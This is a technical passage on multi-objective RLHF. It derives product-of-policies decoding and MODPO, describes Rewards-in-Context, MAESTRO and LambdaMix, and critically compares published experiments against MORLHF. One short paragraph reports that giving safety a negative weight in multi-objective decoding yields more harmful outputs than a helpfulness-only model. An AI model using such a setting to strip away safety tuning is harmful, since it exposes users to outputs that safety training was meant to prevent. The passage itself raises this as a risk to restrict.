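$$\prod_i \pi_i^{w_i} \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,w_1+\dots+w_n}\;\frac{\exp\!\big(\sum_i w_i r_i/\beta\big)}{\prod_i Z_i^{w_i}} \;=\; \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\;e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}/\beta}}{\prod_i Z_i^{w_i}}$$

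The weights sum to one, so the reference policy appears exactly once. The denominator depends only on the prompt, so rescaling the product to make the probabilities add up to one gives the ideal MORLHF policy without a weighted training run.

The three-response example confirms this. With β at 1, these are the ideal policies for each reward alone and two ways of combining them at equal weights:

| Policy | Refusal | Guarded answer | Unguarded answer |
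|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.016 | 0.178 | 0.806 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.626 | 0.345 | 0.029 |
| Product, rescaled | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Coin flip between the two | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

The product matches the equal-weights policy calculated earlier. Picking one of the two models by coin flip produces the guarded answer about half as often as the product does, and it scores lower on both objectives (0.78 and 0.07, against 0.90 and 0.29). Multiplication favours responses that are reasonably likely under both models, which suits a compromise.

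The derivation covers probabilities of whole responses, but language models write one token at a time. Shi and colleagues apply the product to the next token and take the one with the highest value. They acknowledge that working at the token level may reduce performance. The exact rule for the next token $a$ after the text so far, $y_{<t}$, has an extra factor:

$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(a\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\prod_i \pi_i(a\mid x,y_{<t})^{w_i}\;\times\;S(a), \qquad S(a)=\sum_{c}\prod_i \pi_i(c\mid x,y_{<t},a)^{w_i}$$

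The sum runs over every possible continuation $c$. $S(a)$ is 1 if the models assign the same probabilities to what follows $a$, and it shrinks as their probabilities diverge. Nobody can compute $S(a)$ for a real model, so token-by-token decoding in effect treats it as 1 everywhere. Decoding this way therefore gives too much probability to openings after which the models' predictions diverge.

Suppose the refusal begins with "Sorry" and both answers begin with "Sure". After "Sorry", the two models give the same probabilities. After "Sure", the helpful model favors the unguarded answer and the harmless model favors the guarded one, and $S$ is only 0.66. Sampling from the token-by-token product at equal weights gives the refusal a probability of 14% instead of 20%.

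Always taking the top token can change which response the model gives. At a helpfulness weight of 0.15, refusing is the most probable response under the exact policy, at 50%, but the token rule picks "Sure" over "Sorry" and produces the guarded answer.

Real single-reward models are also imperfect. Shi and colleagues bound the resulting loss for the whole-response product. They assume that no response's log-probability is off by more than $L$ under any of the models, and that the reference policy's KL divergence from each model and from its ideal version is at most $C$. The combined policy then falls short of the optimum by at most $2e^{C}L$. This guarantee is weak for long responses, because $L$ is the worst error over all responses and small errors add up. For example, a consistent 1% error in each token's probability gives an $L$ of about 2 for a 200-token response.

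Multi-objective decoding reduces training but takes more computation and memory in use. With two objectives, every token takes two model evaluations, and both models must be in memory, although storing them as adapters on a shared base reduces the memory needed. The models must share a vocabulary but can differ in size and design. Shi and colleagues combined two 13-billion-parameter models with a 7-billion-parameter one, which isn't possible with parameter averaging.

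Rewarded soups and multi-objective decoding would be the same method if training changed only a model's last layer. That layer turns the model's internal state into token scores by a linear operation, so averaging its parameters averages the scores, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Changes to earlier layers pass through non-linear steps, so the two methods give different results. With either method, adding an objective takes only one more training run.

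### Turning the weighted objective into a classification loss

Like DPO, MODPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons instead of using reinforcement learning, but it still needs one model per weighting.

The derivation starts from the earlier expression for the weighted reward in terms of the ideal policy. Suppose the developer has comparisons for helpfulness, with score $h$ and weight $w_h$, and a trained reward model for harmlessness, with score $s$ and weight $w_s$. Solving for the helpfulness score gives

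$$h(x,y)=\frac{1}{w_h}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z_{\mathbf{w}}(x)-w_s\,s(x,y)\right]$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference in helpfulness between the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$. The term with $Z_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the same for both, so it cancels, and with it goes the one quantity that nobody can compute. Putting the difference into the usual loss and replacing the ideal policy with the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, gives

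$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_h}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]-\frac{w_s}{w_h}\big[s(x,y_c)-s(x,y_r)\big]\right)$$

The last term is the margin. Without it, and with $w_h$ at 1, this is the ordinary DPO loss.

With the margin, a policy trained on helpfulness comparisons is also optimized for harmlessness. In the three-response example, the unguarded answer is one point more helpful than the guarded one and three points less harmless. Because of the helpfulness gap, annotators comparing the two for helpfulness pick the unguarded answer 73% of the time. At equal weights and β = 1, the loss is lowest when the expression inside σ equals the true helpfulness gap of 1. If Δ is the bracketed difference of log-ratios, this means 2Δ + 3 = 1, so Δ = −1.

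The policy should therefore make the unguarded answer less likely relative to the guarded one, by a factor of $e^{-1}$ or 0.37, even though annotators usually preferred the unguarded answer. This changes the ratio of their probabilities from 1.67 under the reference policy to 0.61, the ratio in the ideal MORLHF policy (0.30 to 0.50).

Training takes less compute because it needs no new responses and no value model. Zhou and colleagues added only two lines of code to DPO. In their safety experiment, the harmlessness reward model was a language model trained with DPO, so it also served as the finished model for a helpfulness weight of zero.

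That case needs separate treatment because the loss divides by $w_h$. At a helpfulness weight of 0.1, the margin multiplies errors in the harmlessness score by nine.

MODPO reaches the MORLHF optimum if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, the harmlessness scores are accurate and the comparisons cover the responses that matter. The last condition is the hardest to meet. PPO trains on scored responses from the current policy, so it can correct bad behavior when it appears, while MODPO trains only on responses collected beforehand.

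The method does not strictly need human comparisons. Zhou and colleagues show that a developer can label pairs of responses at random instead. These labels carry no preference, so all the guidance comes from the rewards in the margin.

### Asking for scores in the prompt

Rewards-in-Context trains one model for all weightings, mostly by supervised learning. Yang and colleagues proceed as follows:

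1. Score every response in the dataset with each reward model, and standardise each reward.
2. Write the scores into the prompt, each after a marker for its reward.
3. Train the model to reproduce the response, given the prompt and its scores. Good and bad responses are both useful here, because the scores tell them apart.
4. Ask the trained model for high scores on new samples of prompts, score what it writes, and discard any response that falls below the 70th percentile on every reward.
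5. Train again on the remaining responses, together with the best of the original data.

Steps 4 and 5 form one online round, which makes up for the shortage of responses that score highly on both objectives. In the 2024 experiment, the first supervised stage took 54.0 GPU hours for 20,000 steps, and each online round took another 49.6. A round had 4,000 training steps, which would take about 11 hours at the same speed. Generating and scoring 20,000 responses probably took most of the remaining time, which helps explain why PPO, which has to keep generating new responses, takes so much compute.

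The model takes target scores, so Yang and colleagues use a rule to convert a user's objective weights into targets. The rule sets the target at the maximum score for any objective with at least an equal share of the weight, and proportionally lower for the others. Standardised scores run from about −4 to 4. With two objectives weighted 0.7 and 0.3, the first target is 4 and the second is 0.8, which is 60% of the way up the range. At equal weights, both targets are 4.

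Rewards-in-Context derives the rule from a simplified optimisation problem with an assumed limit on which combinations of scores are possible. Its training never maximises a weighted sum, so unlike MODPO and multi-objective decoding, it has no exact match to the ideal MORLHF policy. It depends on the model having learned what the scores mean well enough to write responses for combinations that are rare in its training data. It also requires the range of each reward in advance.

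### Training one policy on many weightings

MAESTRO uses reinforcement learning, as MORLHF does, but varies the objective weights during a single run. Each prompt includes the weights in words, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and then a short description of each objective. PPO trains the policy on the reward weighted in those proportions.

The developer has to decide which weightings to train on. Earlier conditioned policies drew them from a fixed distribution, and Lee and colleagues show how this can improve the average while making some weightings worse. Suppose one policy gains a point at 90% of the weightings and loses a point at the other 10%. Its average rises by 0.8 points, so training on the average favours it, although users at that 10% are worse off.

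MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution as it trains. The weightings come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of numbers that sum to one, with a parameter $\alpha_i$ for each objective. Parameters of 5 and 5 concentrate practice near equal weights, 0.5 and 0.5 favour the ends, and 1 and 1 spread it evenly. Training looks for

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

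by alternating between two updates. First, the policy answers a batch of eight prompts at randomly drawn weightings, and the method multiplies each $\alpha_i$ by $e^{-\eta g_i}$. Here $g_i$ is an estimate of how the average score changes with $\alpha_i$, and $\eta$ is a step size. This moves practice towards weightings with low scores. PPO then updates the policy on 64 prompts at weightings drawn from the new distribution.

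However, a low score doesn't prove that the policy is badly trained at that weighting. In the three-response example without a KL penalty, the best possible weighted score is 2 when either objective has all the weight but only 1 at equal weights, so even a perfect policy would score lowest at equal weights. The smoothed ranks that MAESTRO uses to choose weightings don't solve this, because they don't measure how far the policy is from the best achievable result either.

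The method also assumes that one network can come close to the best policy at every weighting. Its training uses about as much computation for all weightings as a MORLHF run uses for one, so the network must learn most of its behaviour at any requested weighting from training on the others. This is plausible for the many skills that all weightings share, but less plausible for behaviour that only a few require.

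Sharing also changes the effect of the KL penalty. If the policy ignored the weights in its prompt, it would in effect train on the average weighting. With two objectives, each reward would then count half as much against the penalty as in a single-reward run with the same β. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing β by the number of objectives to correct for this. The front improved when they did this, but they also let the policy move further from the reference policy in those runs, which may explain part of the gain.

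LambdaMix conditions the model through its parameters instead of its prompt. Karouzos and Aletras freeze the base model and give each objective its own adapter, a pair of small matrices $A_i$ and $B_i$ whose product is added to a layer's parameters $W_0$:

$$W(\mathbf{w})=W_0+c\sum_i w_i\,B_iA_i$$

where $c$ is a constant. This is close to what rewarded soups does when the single-reward models are adapters. The difference lies in when the mixing happens. Rewarded soups trains each adapter alone and mixes them at the end, and nothing in training checks that the mixture works. LambdaMix mixes the adapters before generating each training response and uses the same objective weights for the mixture and the reward. Each adapter therefore learns from both rewards, on responses that the two adapters produced together. The method doesn't need the rewards to have a convenient shape, because training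 can adapt the two ends of the line to make the points between them work.

Training starts at equal weights and widens the range of weightings over 500 updates. It cycles through four weightings: the two ends of the range, the middle and one drawn at random. For any other weighting, the method relies on the model's behaviour changing smoothly between the weightings used in training.

The method depends on changing the mixture and the reward weights together. With the full method on Qwen3.5-9B, average helpfulness varied by 1.93 points across eleven weightings. It varied by only 0.12 points when the mixture changed but the reward weights stayed equal, and by 0.14 when the reward weights changed but the mixture stayed equal. Once a user has chosen a weighting, the developer can merge the mixed adapters into the base model, so running it takes no more compute than running a model trained for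 that weighting.

All of these methods except MODPO allow the weights to be chosen after training, which saves computation but also changes who can set them. A developer with a MORLHF grid can decline to release the models trained with little weight on harmlessness. With methods that allow the choice after training, the developer has to restrict the weights instead. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could ask for harmful target scores, and Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings and restricting them where needed.

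Multi-objective decoding still works with negative weights. When Shi and colleagues gave safety a negative weight, the responses were more harmful than those of the helpfulness model alone. Anyone who can run a safety-trained model alongside another model and read both models' token probabilities could do the same.

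## How the method compares with its rivals in experiments

The highest possible weighted score for a given set of objective weights is unknown, so nobody can check directly whether a MORLHF run has reached it. But if a rival method scores higher on the same weighted sum under the same conditions, the run fell short. Several groups have made such comparisons since 2023. MORLHF won some of the early ones and lost others. It mostly lost in two detailed comparisons from late 2026, and the published figures give some clues about why.

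### The comparisons of 2023 and 2024

Rame and colleagues compared MORLHF with rewarded soups on two summarisation datasets. They trained LLaMA-7B on the rewards for completeness and factual accuracy described earlier, and graded the test summaries with the same two reward models. Their hypervolume measures uncovered area, so lower is better. MORLHF did better than soups on news articles (0.340 against 0.367) and worse on Reddit posts (1.186 against 1.176).

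The two methods share the ends of their fronts, because a soup with all the weight on one reward is the model trained on that reward. Any difference between them therefore comes from the middle, where MORLHF trains new models and soups only average parameters. The extra training cut the uncovered area by 7% on the news articles. It didn't help on the Reddit posts, where the difference was under 1% and could easily be chance. For an assistant task, the researchers ran MORLHF only at equal weights, and the soup front passed through its result. But both rewards in that task measured whether an answer was adequate, so the result is weak evidence about balancing helpfulness against harmlessness.

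Yang and colleagues tested helpfulness and harmlessness as objectives in 2024, with Llama 2 7B trained on HH-RLHF. They used the reward models from training to score answers to 2,000 test prompts. MORLHF consistently beat rewarded soups, but Rewards-in-Context, which puts target scores in the prompt, had a better Pareto front than either. They ran MORLHF at only five weightings (0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1) and the other two methods in steps of 0.1.

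On Reddit summaries, Rewards-in-Context had a larger lead, and Yang and colleagues suspect the starting model was the reason. MORLHF and soups began from a model fine-tuned on preferred summaries, which had become less faithful to the posts than the original Llama 2. Reinforcement learning then had to restore that faithfulness while the KL penalty discouraged moving away from the fine-tuned model. Rewards-in-Context started from the original Llama 2 and had no such penalty.

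Rewards-in-Context's lead on helpfulness and harmlessness has not held up well. In 2026, Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same base model and reward models as the 2024 study, but on BeaverTails. Rewards-in-Context had a hypervolume of 6.60, against 8.79 for rewarded soups (higher is better). They also rescored the answers from both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF with reward models that none of the methods had trained on. On both datasets, the Rewards-in-Context front fell well inside those of the methods that use reinforcement learning. Part of its earlier lead may therefore have come from fitting the reward models used to score it.

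Multi-objective decoding multiplies the next-token probabilities of single-reward models. Shi and colleagues tested it at eleven weightings on Llama 2 7B models trained with PPO, and graded the outputs with ready-made reward models. Its Pareto front generally lay above MORLHF's on Reddit summaries, with rewards for quality and faithfulness, but it fell behind MORLHF on HH-RLHF when balancing harmlessness and humour.

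The result on summaries is surprising, because even with perfect single-reward models, decoding is designed only to reproduce the ideal MORLHF policy. Either the MORLHF runs fell short of that policy or decoding moved further from the reference policy. Shi and colleagues ran MORLHF with the settings for a single reward instead of tuning it. They also couldn't measure decoding's KL divergence from the reference policy, because their method always takes the top token and so gives no policy to sample from. Taking the top token tends to favour a model's most characteristic responses, which may raise the scores much as a lower β would.

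Zhou and colleagues compared MORLHF with MODPO, their version of DPO for several objectives, on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, using six weightings and two values of β. In one experiment, two existing reward models labelled the training comparisons and graded the results in place of people. MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's at both values of β. MODPO was generally better on helpfulness and MORLHF slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a policy trained by trial and error soon learns to refuse. In the other experiment, both methods learned from the dataset's human labels, and MODPO had the better front when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the starting model's.

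The comparison also covered distance from the reference policy, which few of these studies measure. With β at 0.1, MODPO and multi-objective RLHF gained about the same reward for the same KL divergence. With β at 0.5, MODPO had a clearer lead but had moved somewhat further from the reference policy.

Neither experiment strictly tests premise 4. MORLHF maximised reward models fitted to the labels, while the graders were either the models that had produced the labels or GPT models. A MORLHF run could therefore have reached the maximum of its own weighted sum of rewards and still lost. The researchers also tested each model every tenth of an epoch and plotted only the checkpoints that lay on a front. Selecting good checkpoints this way hides some instability and favours whichever method fluctuates more.

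### One conditioned policy against eleven separate runs

Lee and colleagues (2026) tested MORLHF on a full grid of eleven weightings. They trained Llama 2 7B with PPO on HH-RLHF and on BeaverTails, and scored the outputs with the same reward models used in training. Their conditioned policy, MAESTRO, matched or exceeded the MORLHF front for helpfulness and harmlessness, even though MORLHF used a separate training run for each weighting.

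That finding is based on plotted fronts. The paper reports averages over five seeds for the methods that need less compute but not for MORLHF, so readers can't tell how much of any lead over MORLHF is due to chance. The table gives the averages for helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails. Xie and colleagues proposed Bone Soups, and Panacea is a policy conditioned on the objective weights through its parameters. The last column gives the published lowest weighted score and the gap between the lowest and highest.

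| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Lowest weighted score | Highest weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.33 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.19 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.56 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.92 |

MAESTRO's lead over the other low-compute methods is far larger than the spread between seeds, which was 0.04 for its average weighted score. The last column also allows a rough comparison with the missing oracle, MORLHF. Weighted scores on this task are highest at the ends of the grid, where one reward has all the weight. At those points, a soup and a MORLHF run are both just a model trained on that one reward. Those models reached 2.33, while MAESTRO never got above 1.92, so dedicated training probably beat MAESTRO by 0.4 points or more at at least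 one end.

MAESTRO's advantage must lie in the middle, where the objectives conflict most. The experiment on rescaled gradients described earlier had a similar pattern, with MORLHF weakest at the balanced weights.

The KL penalty could explain the shortfall at the ends, because the same β restrains a shared policy more than a single-reward run. At equal weights, a MORLHF run also counts each reward for half, so this difference disappears and can't explain why MAESTRO did well in the middle.

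The prompts might explain the gap between MAESTRO and MORLHF. MAESTRO's prompt describes each objective, defining helpfulness as a "thorough, professional, fact-rich response with details", while MORLHF's models get only the user's question. MAESTRO's KL penalty also compares the policy with the starting model under the same long prompt, so any improvement that comes from the description alone adds no penalty. When Lee and colleagues removed the descriptions, the Pareto front got worse, especially at the extremes. But prompts alone barely steered the untrained model, and trained policies covered four to five times its range of scores, even on a pair of objectives they had not trained on.

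Tuning was also uneven, since the researchers tried three learning rates each for MAESTRO, Bone Soups and Panacea but report no such search for MORLHF. But MAESTRO still ranked first when they rescored the answers with the reward models not used in training, so its lead doesn't come only from exploiting the training rewards.

The results for summarizing Reddit posts were much less clear. MAESTRO had a hypervolume of 1.478 and Bone Soups had 1.470, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Panacea had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods (0.790) but the highest average weighted score (0.670, against 0.604 for MAESTRO). Hypervolume is therefore a poor test of premise 4, because a method can cover little of the front and still score well on average at the requested weights. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly the same summaries at every weighting,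 while those from MORLHF's eleven models differed slightly.

### One model against ten

Separately trained models did worst against a rival method in an experiment that Karouzos and Aletras published in November 2026. They trained four base models on 38,641 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The Beaver models provided the rewards during training and also graded responses to 1,354 test prompts. For each base model, they trained five separate models with GRPO and five with GDPO, one for each helpfulness weight (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). Their own method, LambdaMix, mixes two jointly trained adapters.

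On Qwen3.5-9B at equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.586 for helpfulness and 8.487 for harmlessness, compared with 5.040 and 7.747 for the GDPO model trained for equal weights. At this one setting, LambdaMix beat all ten separate models on both scores. The table compares hypervolumes (higher is better) for the four base models. "Merged ends" is the rewarded soups method applied to the GDPO models at weights of 0 and 1, and "prompted" is a conditioned policy that receives the objective weights in its prompt.

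| Base model | Five GRPO models | Five GDPO models | Merged ends | Prompted | LambdaMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.756 | 0.739 | 0.737 | 0.747 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.740 | 0.741 | 0.743 | 0.776 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.750 | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.796 | 0.855 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.471 | 0.463 | 0.624 | 0.440 | 0.763 |

The 2023 result also held on the three newer Qwen models. Merging two end models gave almost the same hypervolume as training five, within 0.004. The prompted policy beat the GDPO models on all three, although it used one adapter of the same size and a fifth of the training responses. Like MAESTRO, the prompted policy had a prompt that named the objectives, which the separate models lacked.

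The Olmo figures are inconsistent. Merging with all the weight on one adapter returns that adapter, so the merged models and the GDPO models should have the same two endpoints. The merged models' helpfulness never fell as the weight on helpfulness rose, and it spanned 2.95 points, so the endpoints must be 2.95 points apart. But the five GDPO models, which should include both endpoints, spanned only 0.53 points. The researchers must have trained or scored some of these models differently from how the paper describes. Until someone explains the mismatch, the Olmo row is weak evidence against MORLHF.

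The results on Qwen3.5-9B are harder to dismiss. LambdaMix had eleven weightings and the separate models five, but a finer grid would hardly have helped. The GDPO models' scores covered 0.45 points of helpfulness and 0.63 of harmlessness. On the paper's scale, where 18 points of either score equal 1, extra models within that range could add at most

$$\frac{0.45}{18}\times\frac{0.63}{18}\approx 0.0009$$

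to a hypervolume that trailed by 0.133.

Conflict between the objectives isn't the explanation either. Two of the ten models were trained only for helpfulness, so they had no competing objective, yet LambdaMix was more helpful than both while giving harmlessness equal weight. Those two runs must have stopped well short of what the base model could achieve, or stayed closer to the reference policy than LambdaMix did.

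A control experiment in the same paper points to how the researchers trained the separate models. They trained LambdaMix's two adapters with both the mixture and the reward weights fixed at one half, which is in effect a MORLHF run with equal weights and GDPO's normalisation. They then tested eleven mixtures of the two adapters. The mixtures hardly differed, and the researchers report a hypervolume of 0.8203.

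The paper doesn't list the control's scores, but the hypervolume gives a lower bound on them. The scaled score is $(s+9)/18$, where $s$ is the raw score. A front can't cover more than the rectangle formed by its best helpfulness and its best harmlessness, so the product of these two scaled scores is at least the hypervolume, 0.8203. Their sum is therefore at least $2\sqrt{0.8203}=1.811$. The eleven mixtures differed by at most 0.117 points on helpfulness and 0.169 on harmlessness, or 0.016 in total after scaling. So even the worst mixture's scaled scores added up to at least 1.795, which corresponds to an average raw score of about 7.16.

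| Model, tested at equal weights | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|
| GDPO model trained for equal weights | 6.39 |
| LambdaMix | 7.04 |
| LambdaMix's adapters trained only for equal weights | at least 7.16 |

At the weighting it was trained for, the dedicated model did better than the conditioned policy, as the oracle argument predicts. The model that did worse than LambdaMix was a separate dedicated GDPO run, which scored at least 0.77 points below the control. That gap is much larger than the 0.12 points between the control and LambdaMix, which comes from single runs and could be chance.

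The control and the separate GDPO model had the same rewards, normalisation, prompts and number of updates, but the control had two adapters, with 13.2 million parameters in total, and the separate model had one, with 6.6 million. The adapters' starting values may also have differed. One of an adapter's two matrices starts at zero, so early changes to the model are proportional to the size of the other.

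LambdaMix starts the entries of that other matrix at random values between −0.35 and 0.35. The default range in PEFT, the software library the researchers used, is about −0.016 to 0.016 for a layer with 4,096 inputs. If the separate models kept the default, the same learning rate would have changed them far more slowly. The paper doesn't give their starting values, so this is a guess, but it would explain why even the helpfulness-only models made so little progress.

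### What it means when a rival wins

If a rival policy gets a higher weighted score than the MORLHF run on the reward models that MORLHF trained on, the important comparison is between the rival's lead and any extra KL penalty. That extra penalty is β times the difference between the two policies' KL divergences from the reference model.

If the rival's lead in reward is larger than its extra KL penalty, and the MORLHF model could have represented the rival's policy, the run missed its optimum and premise 4 fails for that run. If the extra penalty is larger, the rival moved further from the reference model than the penalty makes worthwhile, and its win doesn't count against the premise. With β at 0.2, the value Lee and colleagues list, an extra KL divergence of 0.5 would cancel a lead of 0.1. Neither of the 2026 papers reports these divergences, so neither result shows whether the premise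 fails. The conversion is less simple for GRPO and GDPO, because they combine the penalty with standardised advantages instead of raw rewards.

If the rival started from a different model, used a different prompt or had a larger adapter, the two methods were optimising over different sets of policies. A higher score for the rival then shows that better behaviour is possible, but not that the MORLHF run could have found it.

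Of the possible causes, poor settings for MORLHF have the best support. In the control on Qwen3.5-9B, a dedicated run improved greatly with different adapters, and Shi and colleagues reused single-reward settings. Unequal starting points are a good explanation for the summarization results of Yang and colleagues, and unequal prompts are a possible explanation for the results with MAESTRO and the prompted Qwen policies. Coarse grids make MORLHF's fronts look worse on a plot, but they can't lower its score at a weighting it was trained for.

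Noise matters most for the small differences. If two methods are equally good and each run's weighted score varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, one will lead the other by at least 0.1 in about half of all comparisons. A Pareto front built from separate runs also keeps the lucky runs and leaves out those that other points dominate. Training would have to be much noisier than in this example to produce a lead as large as LambdaMix's on Qwen3.5-9B by chance.

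Another possibility is that training on many weightings helps a model at each of them. At equal weights, the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness partly cancel from the start. A conditioned policy also trains near the ends of the grid, where the signal is clearer, and could apply what it learns there to the middle. This might explain MAESTRO's strength at balanced weights. It doesn't explain LambdaMix's win, since the control did at least as well at equal weights without training on any others. Nobody has yet separated this effect from the differences in prompts and tuning.

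### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair comparison changes only the method, as Rame and colleagues did. A test of premise 4 should therefore keep the reward models and their normalisation, the starting model, the reference policy, the training prompts, and the way of choosing tokens at test time the same across methods. The adapters should also have the same size and starting values. If the conditioned policy's prompt describes the objectives, the MORLHF models should get that description too, with their own weights filled in.

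Every method should also get the same tuning effort. The learning rate, β and training length that suit one reward may not suit a weighted sum, so MORLHF needs its own search, on validation prompts rather than the test set. To find out whether MORLHF can reach the highest weighted score, each run should continue until its validation score stops rising. If the question is instead which method makes the best use of a fixed budget, the whole MORLHF grid should get the same total compute as its rival.

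The main result should be the weighted score at each weighting, with and without the KL penalty, averaged over several seeds. Hypervolume can be reported as well. The reward models used in training can serve as graders for testing premise 4, but a claim that one method produces better assistants requires graders that neither method trained on.

The ends of the weight grid provide an easy check on whether the MORLHF runs were trained well. With all the weight on helpfulness, MORLHF is ordinary single-objective RLHF, and few methods should beat it on helpfulness at the same distance from the reference policy. If a model trained to balance both objectives does beat it, as LambdaMix may have done on Qwen3.5-9B, a poorly trained MORLHF run is the first explanation to consider.

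When a rival beats MORLHF at some weighting, a researcher can start a new MORLHF run from the rival's policy at that weighting, keeping the original reference policy for the KL penalty. If the penalised score rises, the rival hadn't reached the optimum either, and the new model is a stronger baseline than both. If the score doesn't rise over several seeds and learning rates, the rival may be close to the best that this kind of training can find.
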